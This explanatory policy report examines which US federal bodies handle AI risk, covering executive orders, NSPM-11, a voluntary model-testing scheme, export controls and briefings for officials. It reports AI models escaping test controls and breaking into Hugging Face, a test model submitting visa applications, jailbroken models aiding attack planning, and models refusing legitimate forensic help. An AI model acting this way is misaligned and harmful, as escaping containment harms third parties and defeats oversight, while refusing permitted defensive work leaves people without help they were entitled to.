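# Who in the US government should understand and handle AI risk: briefings for officials and the choice of an agency

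## How the federal government takes on a new risk

No single federal body in the United States is responsible for handling the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several departments, some commissions and a White House task force are each involved, and Congress has not yet decided whether one of them or a new body should take charge. In this debate, AI risk means severe harm from the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or weapons, the loss of control over AI systems, or large accidents. Much of the disagreement about who should handle it depends on features of American government such as who creates an agency, who funds it and who can fire its head.

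Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model is usually ordinary a year later. A presidential order of June 2026 uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model that the director of the National Security Agency designates because of its measured cyber capabilities. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in computer code that a hostile user might use it to break into sensitive systems.

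Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users did not authorise and, in the severe case, that nobody can stop or correct it. Less severe cases have already occurred. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes frontier models that carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Neither case is close to a system escaping human control altogether, which is the outcome that most worries people who use the term.

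### Laws, money and committees

An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law or a presidential order gives it. The firmest source is an authorising law, in which Congress sets up a body or programme and says what it may do. Congress provides money separately through an appropriation, a law, normally annual, that permits an agency to spend a given sum for a given purpose. An agency can therefore have a duty but no funds to carry it out.

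A congressional committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may write bills and oversee agencies. Bills normally pass through a committee before the full House or Senate votes, so committee leaders have reason to defend their jurisdiction. When House Democrats considered a special panel on AI in the autumn of 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committee approval is only an early step. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved that summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

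An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. It needs no vote and takes effect at once, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. For example, an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, where the law allows. A president cannot use an order to grant an agency powers that Congress has withheld, or to spend money that Congress has not provided.

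Both limits appear in the White House's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its closing provisions leave each department's existing legal authority intact, make everything in the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and create no right that anyone could enforce in court. Without a new appropriation, Trump asked his budget director to find out whether any existing grant programme had money to spare for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

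### Four kinds of federal body

The federal government can assign responsibility for a new risk to four kinds of places, compared below. In the comparison, a "binding rule" is a regulation that private companies must obey or face a penalty. Any agency that issues one needs authority from Congress and must follow procedures set by laws such as the Administrative Procedure Act.

| Type of body | Who creates it | Who can dismiss its head | Can it bind companies? | How long it lasts |
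|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet department (Commerce) | Congress, by statute | The president, at will | Yes, where a statute gives it the power | Until Congress abolishes it |
| Independent commission (Federal Trade Commission) | Congress, by statute | The president, at will, in most cases since June 2026 | Yes, where a statute gives it the power | Until Congress abolishes it |
| Office inside a department (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Congress by statute, or the department's head by internal decision | Usually the department's head | Only with powers that a statute gives to it or its department | As long as the statute stands or, without one, as long as the department's leaders want it |
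| White House task force (Super Intelligence Force) | The president | The president | No, though its members may hold such powers in their own posts | As long as the president wants it |

Cabinet departments are the oldest of these. The First Congress created three in 1789, and the president has appointed and dismissed their heads ever since, with the Senate's consent required for appointments. A department covers many subjects, so its secretary has much to attend to besides any one technology.

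Independent commissions have changed the most, and very recently. Several members lead a commission, usually with a bare majority from the president's party, and Congress used this form to limit the White House's control over some regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms and gets its powers from more than 80 statutes. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

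The majority of six justices reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one person. Anyone who wields part of that power must therefore answer to the president, who answers in turn to the voters. The three dissenters pointed to more than a century of practice, going back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, and asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be the exception. (On the same day, in a separate case, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".)

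The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of other commissions at will too. The Court counted three activities as executive: issuing regulations for private parties, judging cases in-house, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. An AI regulator would need to do at least one of these to constrain a company, and on the Court's reasoning, that would put its head under the president's control.

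Congress can still give a commission some independence from the White House. It can require a quorum, so that the commission cannot act with too many vacancies, or require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that a politically balanced commission needs votes from both parties. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules can make an agency act slowly or not at all.

Congress can also abolish an agency, break it up or take back its powers, but in practice agencies last. It is harder for Congress to recover powers from the executive branch than to grant them. Justice Gorsuch, who sided with the majority, observed that a president would probably veto any law that reduced his own regulatory power, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

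An office inside a department may not need its own statute. The Justice Department's leadership created a Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum dated October 13, 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force coordinates the department's investigations and lawsuits that involve AI, and it takes over the work of an earlier AI task force the attorney general announced only in January. A department's head can set up a unit like this within weeks and fold it into another within the year. An office with its own statute is more secure and may have strong powers. For example, three bills under discussion in December 2026 would each place a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

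A White House task force is even quicker to create. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, 2026. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, he wrote that it would report to him and his chief of staff but did not say what authority it would have. Eleven days later its members adopted a charter that gave them 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. They also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Stan, citing a White House account relayed by Bloomberg, reports that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

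The Force gets what influence it has from the posts its members already hold. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. Its other members include an undersecretary of defence, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the FTC, whose place on a presidential task force suggests that the commission has little independence left. Otherwise, the Force relies on voluntary agreement. On December 3 it met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September, and they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such agreements can move faster than regulation, but a company that misses the deadline faces no evident legal penalty.

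### Knowledge, information and authority

The body chosen to handle a risk may still be unable to do the job. Officials may not understand how AI works or what it can do (a knowledge gap). They may lack access to the models, test results and incident records they need, because companies hold them (an information gap). Or there may be no agency with the legal power or the duty to act on a risk (an authority gap).

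Suppose an engineer at an AI company warns an Energy Department official that an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. The official has no background in AI and cannot tell whether this is an emergency or an exaggeration. Two specialists spend an afternoon showing her what such models do and how to read the test results. Now much better informed, she asks the company for access to the model. The company refuses, and she finds no law that requires it to agree.

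Now suppose the company relents. Her staff repeat the tests and confirm the danger, and she wants to delay the release. Her lawyers find nothing in the statutes the department administers that would allow it, so the model goes on sale on Tuesday even though she understands the problem and has seen the evidence.

If Congress gave an official only the power to halt any dangerous AI model, she would not know which model to halt. If she also had the company's records, she would still need someone to explain them. A new statute can give her authority, a duty to report can give her information, and a briefing can help her understand it. These solve different problems, but people can easily treat an argument for one as an argument for all three.

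However, an old law sometimes applies more widely than anyone expected. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that the company then had to shut off all access to both. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On June 30, the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison 2026).

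So the authority gap is only partial. But export controls govern which foreigners may have a technology, and Americans can misuse a model too. The dispute over the evidence also shows that a department may find the power to act before it has settled the facts, at least in public.

The Force's own conduct shows the information gap. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them took on building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks early. The government would need such warnings less if it could detect incidents itself. Officials share part of the knowledge gap with the companies, and briefings cannot close that part because the specialists lack the understanding too. Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand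 why the models do what they do.

### From October 2023 to December 2026

President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, as Klare recounts, he ordered officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements.

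Trump's order of June 2, 2026 partly returned to the earlier policy, with a voluntary scheme for government access to the models most capable in cyber operations before their wider release. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027.

As of December 4, 2026, there was still no federal statute on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals, one of them only a discussion draft. The Associated Press reported the same day that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law.

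## How AI risk is divided among federal agencies

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so the government handles their risks with laws written for other purposes and with two documents that Trump signed in June 2026: the executive order of June 2 and NSPM-11, a memorandum to the national security agencies. Together, the two documents give tasks to more than a dozen departments and offices but leave nobody in charge of some of the most serious risks.

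### Why the risk falls between departments

Congress usually defines an agency's job by a sector of the economy or a type of harm. The Treasury Department looks after the security of the banking system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI investigates computer crime.

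Dividing oversight by sector works when a product belongs mainly to one sector, as an aircraft does, but a frontier model can be used in many. The same model can look for flaws in a bank's payment software, a water utility's control system or a military network, and can help a chemist plan an experiment. Each department has good reason to ask how the model affects its own sector, but none is responsible for deciding whether the model as a whole is too dangerous to release.

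Another difficulty is that most regulators' powers begin when a company sells a product or someone suffers harm. Congress requires approval before a company sells a new drug and a licence before a utility runs a nuclear reactor, but it has set no such requirement for AI models. A model can pick up behaviour during training that its developers did not intend, and developers often test its capabilities with some safeguards switched off. It may therefore be least restrained months before the first customer uses it, when an agency has no product to inspect and may have no harm to investigate.

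Loss of control is the hardest risk to assign to an agency. The police or an intelligence agency can pursue people who misuse AI, and an accident at a power station falls to the regulator of power stations. But no department has a mandate to prevent developers from losing control of their own models, and a developer that does so may be both the source of the problem and one of the victims. The closest provision in the June documents is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. The requirement does not cover models that the government never adopts.

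### Overlap, fragmentation and gaps

Several agencies sharing a problem is normal in American government. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) opens with President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department takes over once they reach the sea. Freeman and Rossi, both law professors, prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy" because agencies that share a problem often do different things.

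"Overlap" here means that Congress gives essentially the same function to more than one agency. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law. In a fragmented system, each agency has authority over a different part of a larger problem. Food safety is an example, with fifteen federal agencies playing some part. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, the Agriculture Department sets them for meat and poultry, and the Environmental Protection Agency limits pesticide residues on food and animal feed.

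Freeman and Rossi then distinguish four ways in which Congress divides a job, and three of them have close parallels in AI policy:

- **The same function.** The National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI both test what models can do in cyber operations, and people in government and industry disagree about which should lead.
- **Related functions.** The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, defends its own networks against AI-assisted attack, while CISA does the same for civilian agencies.
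- **Different missions that affect each other.** In June 2026 CISA had instructions to help hospitals and utilities obtain powerful models for cyber defence. Ten days after Trump issued them, Commerce's export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for every customer.
- **Joint approval.** Several agencies must agree before an activity can go ahead, as with a power line across federal land. Nothing like this exists for the release of an AI model.

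In each of Freeman and Rossi's four types, at least two agencies have some authority, whereas in a gap no agency has any. Freeman and Rossi mention gaps and cite legal scholar Jacob Gersen's work on "underlapping" jurisdiction, but they don't include gaps among the four types. They mostly recommend better coordination, through consultation, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and White House supervision. Coordination can help when agencies already hold the powers they need but use them inconsistently. It does little for a gap, since three agencies that each lack the power to inspect a model will still lack it after coordinating.

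Dividing responsibility among agencies can also hide gaps. Freeman and Rossi give the example of finance, where five federal agencies divided the industry by sector. Critics called the system duplicative, yet some nonbank institutions escaped regulation, and no single agency was responsible for risks to the whole financial system. Similarly, so many departments have AI tasks that people could assume one of them is dealing with loss of control, even if none is.

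Freeman and Rossi consider several explanations for why Congress divides authority like this. Committees may want a share for the agencies they oversee, or lawmakers who disagree may split a job between two agencies as a compromise. The division may also build up without a plan, as each Congress adds to what is already there. The last explanation seems to fit AI best. Congress wrote the laws on exports, computer crime and bank security without frontier models in mind, and it has never voted on how to divide responsibility for AI risk among the agencies that apply them.

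Dividing responsibility also has some advantages, because one agency can catch what another misses. If the offshore-drilling regulator failed to enforce its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find the violation. Similarly, two teams testing a model by different methods might catch problems the other missed, but only if both have access to the model.

### Who does what under the June 2026 documents

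The tasks in the comparison below come from the texts of the White House order and NSPM-11. Each deadline runs from the date of the document that sets it.

| Body | Executive order of June 2 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs (30 days); design the test for covered frontier models and the voluntary sharing scheme with NSA and CISA (60 days) | Contribute to a joint strategy on AI risk and security |
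| NSA | Help design the test and the scheme (60 days); its director designates covered frontier models | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft and copying; help write the joint strategy and standard test methods (120 days) |
| CISA | Issue binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian agencies; help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain AI tools (30 days); help design the test and the scheme (60 days) | No task of its own; its parent department contributes to the joint strategy and to a reserve of outside experts |
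| Commerce | Advise on the test and the scheme, through its standards institute | No task |
| Energy | No task | Apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission; join the partnerships with companies and the exchanges of data and models |
| War (apart from NSA) | Defend its own information systems (30 days) | Update its rules on autonomous weapons (90 days); speed up the purchase of models from several suppliers (120 days); end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies |
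| Director of national intelligence | No task | Give priority to analysing foreign AI; help write the joint strategy, the test methods and a training curriculum (120 days) |
| Justice | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | No task of its own |
| White House offices | The budget office looks for grant money (30 days); the national cyber director, the science adviser and the chief of staff advise on the scheme | The science adviser and budget office plan computing capacity (90 days); they and the national security adviser and cyber director review the joint strategy |

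NSPM-11 also gives the State Department a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats, and the federal personnel office leads the creation of the expert reserve.

Most of the order concerns cyberattacks, because Anthropic's Mythos had already alarmed officials when Trump signed it. NSPM-11 is broader, but its main purpose is to get advanced AI into military and intelligence use quickly. The stated aim of its "joint strategy" on AI risk is to keep the country's most critical AI systems confidential, intact and available, so the strategy is mostly about protecting AI from attackers, rather than about loss of control. The memorandum does direct agencies to prioritise research on controllability, within the limits of their missions and budgets.

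Neither document gives anyone power over private companies simply because they develop AI. The harshest sanction is probably in NSPM-11, which directs the defence secretary and others to cancel contracts, and it affects only companies that sell to the government.

*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an office-by-office guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal jobs, helps show how much the formal tasks leave out. The Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the order. It gained its role after its secretary, Scott Bessent, called the heads of the largest banks together on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The national cyber director's office, which has only a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting, and it has a say at nearly every stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls,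 appears in neither document, but within weeks it was supporting the government's most forceful action against a frontier model.

Horizon expects the division to change again if models become as capable in biology as they are in cyber operations. That seems right, and it is a weakness of the arrangement, because the offices that would handle a biological emergency have no special role in either document and might get one only after a model has caused alarm.

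### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The procedure begins with a classified test of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, NSA and CISA were to develop the test and set a threshold above which a model counts as "covered". The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

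A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. The order also provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection.

Every step that involves the company is voluntary. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days or none. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming on day 29, and it gives them no power to delay the release. Its section on frontier models says nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for a new model.

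The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. Anthropic, for instance, first gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April. The government would therefore see a model released in stages sooner than some news reports suggest. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* describes a 30-day review before public release. If a company intends to keep a model for its own use, there is no planned release to count back from, so there is no 30-day window.

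The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it was very helpful to someone making a biological weapon or repeatedly ignored its developers' instructions.

The scheme is a compromise. According to the legal analysis in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the final figure reflects a dispute between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The same analysis notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. This leaves officials with a good deal of influence over who gets valuable early access to a powerful model.

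In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the scheme was ready. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the scheme covers or who has access to it. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system in the title. Whether that is fair depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part, which the order does not specify.

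### Who was responsible when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. Each stage of the incident involved a different part of the division of responsibilities among federal agencies.

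No federal body had a duty to watch OpenAI's internal test. The Treasury, NSA and CISA were required to design the voluntary scheme, but they had until August 1 to do so. Even once finished, the scheme would have relied on OpenAI to ask for an assessment, and the 30-day window could not have opened for a model with no planned release. CAISI could examine a model if a company offered it one. Commerce had perhaps the only compulsory power, since its June order to Anthropic had covered foreign employees inside the United States. It might have restricted which OpenAI staff could use the model, but it could not have set safety conditions for a test run by Americans.

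A duty to report would perhaps have helped less than expected, because a company cannot report warnings it has missed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's finding that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and failed to act on them. An inspector with access to the records might have noticed the signs, but no agency had the power to send one.

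Over a weekend the agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, exploited flaws in the software that processed it and gained wider access. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The FBI had the power to investigate once it knew about the intrusion. The June order required the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. But the main computer-crime statute punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and it is not obvious that anyone at OpenAI did so. CISA could offer advice, but its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not private companies. The NSA guards classified and military networks, so it had no duty to protect Hugging Face and no evident power to do so.

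Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who the attacker was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither June document required either company to report anything, or required an agency to receive such reports. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but the published text never uses the term again, though the classified annex it provides for might. The FBI could ask questions, but at first it had no evident reason to question OpenAI.

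OpenAI seems to have discovered its own role almost by chance. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company did not notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the discovery from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and why.

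After the incident, the Justice Department could investigate and, with enough evidence of intent, prosecute. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, which would not help a prosecutor prove intent. The Treasury's clearinghouse had a duty to coordinate repairs to software flaws, but only if companies chose to share them. No federal body had a duty to establish the cause and publish it, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

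OpenAI arranged the inquiry itself. It published a 37-page report and asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to write a second, 91-page one. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the groups to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That choice is defensible because many of the key events took place on those days, but it means the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own failures for the earlier period, starting in May, when the behaviour emerged.

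The case combines the problems described earlier. The response to the intrusion was fragmented, and the agencies involved might have handled it better if they had coordinated more closely. The internal test fell into a gap in oversight, because no federal body had a duty to examine it or the power to insist on doing so.

### Commerce's order to Anthropic

A month before the attack, Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The June 12 order took effect immediately and covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. After private negotiations with Anthropic, Commerce let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls four days later. OpenAI also limited public access to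 GPT-5.6 on June 26, after discussions with the administration.

This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent on August 3, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They described the administration's approach as "ad hoc and unpredictable". They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the government not to be passive. But they objected that no company could tell in advance what would lead to a restriction, who would decide or how to appeal. Developers might delay releases as a result, and customers might turn to Chinese models that seemed cheaper and more predictable.

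The evidence for the last point is thin. The senators note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but they do not show that the order caused this. In their more concrete example, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model for some of the forensic work while responding to the attack, because American models kept refusing to help. The American models' safeguards caused those refusals, not a Commerce order, although the senators suggest that fear of the government may make companies overcautious.

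The senators' letter gives Commerce's reasons only second-hand, as a concern about a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). The administration has explained its general approach more fully. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them without burdening them with unnecessary regulation. It adds that new capabilities raise security problems that need coordinated action, and that the government aims to get "the best and safest tech" into use quickly.

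Ten days after the June order, Commerce used export controls to take two leading models offline overnight. This was legally compatible with the June order's ban on mandatory licensing, though the two seem at odds. The ban applies only to what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and a separate clause preserves every department's existing powers. There is also a practical case for discretion, because the government had only just begun to design its tests, and a fixed rule written in May might not have covered whatever worried officials in June. This supports a temporary emergency power more than it supports leaving companies without published standards or a way to appeal.

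The senators asked for answers to nine questions within 30 days. They asked which laws the administration was relying on, how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability, and whether officials had been informally using the threat of export controls to get changes to models. They also asked which agencies and officials were responsible for judging a model's risk and deciding whether to restrict it. They sent the letter to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, but not to the director of the NSA, who decides which models the June order covers.

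## The case for briefing and teaching officials

Many people who want the government to handle AI risk better would start by teaching officials rather than by choosing an agency. They argue that officials who do not understand a technology will either leave it alone or act on it badly, and that the quickest remedy is direct contact with researchers and working models. University programmes, campaign groups, AI companies and some members of Congress hold this view, though they disagree about what officials should learn.

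### Why start with the officials

Legislators themselves often criticize how little their colleagues know about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said at Stanford University in February 2026 that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of the change AI would bring (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*). According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, few lawmakers had heard of deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) before 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall that faked President Biden's voice.

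ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, makes the most ambitious version of the argument. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at everything, though the administration uses the word for AI in general. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes an "awareness gap" about superintelligence. Preventing it would take money, political will and diplomatic leverage, and ControlAI argues that awareness has to come before policy because governments will not commit these against a danger they do not believe in. It says its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risk and who support the campaign by the end of the meeting.

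Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, told Axios that contact with AI companies helps ensure that Congress is "asking the right questions". This claim is more modest and easier to defend. House members usually get five minutes with a witness at a hearing, and a member who spends that time asking whether a model is conscious may never get to ask whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

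### Three days at Stanford

The longest format is a residential course for congressional staff, who draft most bills and prepare most of the questions. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) scheduled its 2026 course for August 10 to 12. The printed programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 24 staffers. Nineteen worked for individual members, eleven for Democrats and eight for Republicans, and five worked for committees or party policy groups.

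Some of these staffers worked mainly on AI, but many did not. The adviser who handled AI for Representative Sara Jacobs also covered energy, the environment, agriculture, transport and infrastructure, and another participant covered health. The course was similarly broad. Each class below was to last an hour, except the national security class, which was to last 90 minutes.

| Day | Class | Planned content |
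|---|---|---|
| Monday | Human-centred AI | Why designers should involve users, communities and experts from outside engineering |
| | Data | How developers obtain and clean data; bias, privacy and ownership |
| | Computing power and chips | How chips affect what models can do; energy use and national competitiveness |
| | Safe and robust AI | Driverless vehicles and aircraft, biased inputs, changing conditions |
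| | Governance | Laws, guidelines and government institutes that evaluate models |
| Tuesday | Health care | Diagnosis, evaluation of medical devices, liability |
| | Robotics | Machines that move and act in the physical world |
| | Education | Support for teachers; the privacy of children's data |
| | AI in government | Present uses, and the staff and public trust they need |
| | The role of business | Investors and executives on start-ups and company ethics |
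| Wednesday | Scientific discovery | Proteins, climate models, new materials |
| | Energy | The power that frontier AI needs and how to supply it |
| | National security | Espionage, intelligence and strategic competition |
| | Updating the law | Applying laws that predate the internet |
| | AI agents | How systems that act for a user work; jobs, security flaws, delegation of control |

The schedule also included visits to a robotics centre and a national laboratory, and an event each evening. On Monday an economist was to speak about AI and work. Tuesday's dinner featured Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, with Fei-Fei Li, who founded the institute, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Stanford staff planned to review the main ideas and take questions at breakfast on the last two days.

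A staffer could learn a lot from this, but little of it is about the risk of severe harm from AI. The class on safety is mostly about vehicles and aircraft. Only the description of the last of the fifteen classes, on agents, mentions handing control to AI systems, and only in a phrase. OpenAI had admitted three weeks earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The speakers may well have said more about severe risks than the programme suggests, since the moderator of the agents class builds tests of AI hacking ability and one of the governance speakers had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

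### Live demonstrations

On April 22, the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed demonstration of AI models with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Homeland Security research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Nickel reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that the session was open to all House members and that they could use the models themselves. Battafarano writes in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* that researchers and students led the session. They showed that models without safeguards would help a user plan violent attacks.

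Members came out alarmed. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said Congress was "light years behind". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports both remarks and says that the two companies gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings that week on their new models and the danger to critical infrastructure.

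Anthropic returned on May 13 to demonstrate Mythos to the members. The presenters were Logan Graham, from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy team. The members watched Mythos find flaws in software and reason through them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). They asked about keeping advanced chips from China, safeguards on future models and the security of water systems. They also asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, was affecting other agencies' use of its models.

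People seem to have drawn different lessons from the two demonstrations. After the first, members called for guardrails. After the second, a committee aide said it had shown how urgently the civilian agencies' defenders needed access to the most advanced American models. Both conclusions may be right, but the second also suited Anthropic, whose model CISA reportedly could not yet fully use. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) records that witnesses at a later public hearing said AI both strengthened cyber defences and made attacks easier for criminals and hostile states.

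A few comments from people leaving a session are weak evidence that they learned anything. Pfluger's remark shows that the session frightened him, but not that he could now tell a worrying test result from a trivial one. Fear may still be useful if it leads a member to hire someone who can make that distinction.

### A panel and a roundtable

Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). He chose the speakers for their distance from the industry, and no AI company was on the list. Three people would speak for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and prominent critic of AI's direction; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which urges more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.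 They were to discuss the attack, what Sanders called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, and a possible pause in its development.

Choosing speakers this way can make the field look more united than it is. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that all four researchers at a public panel Sanders held in April agreed that warnings such as Hinton's, which gives AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, were not exaggerated. Two of the four were Chinese, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, according to Pekingnology. Someone who heard only the panel might not have learned that informed people disagree about the danger.

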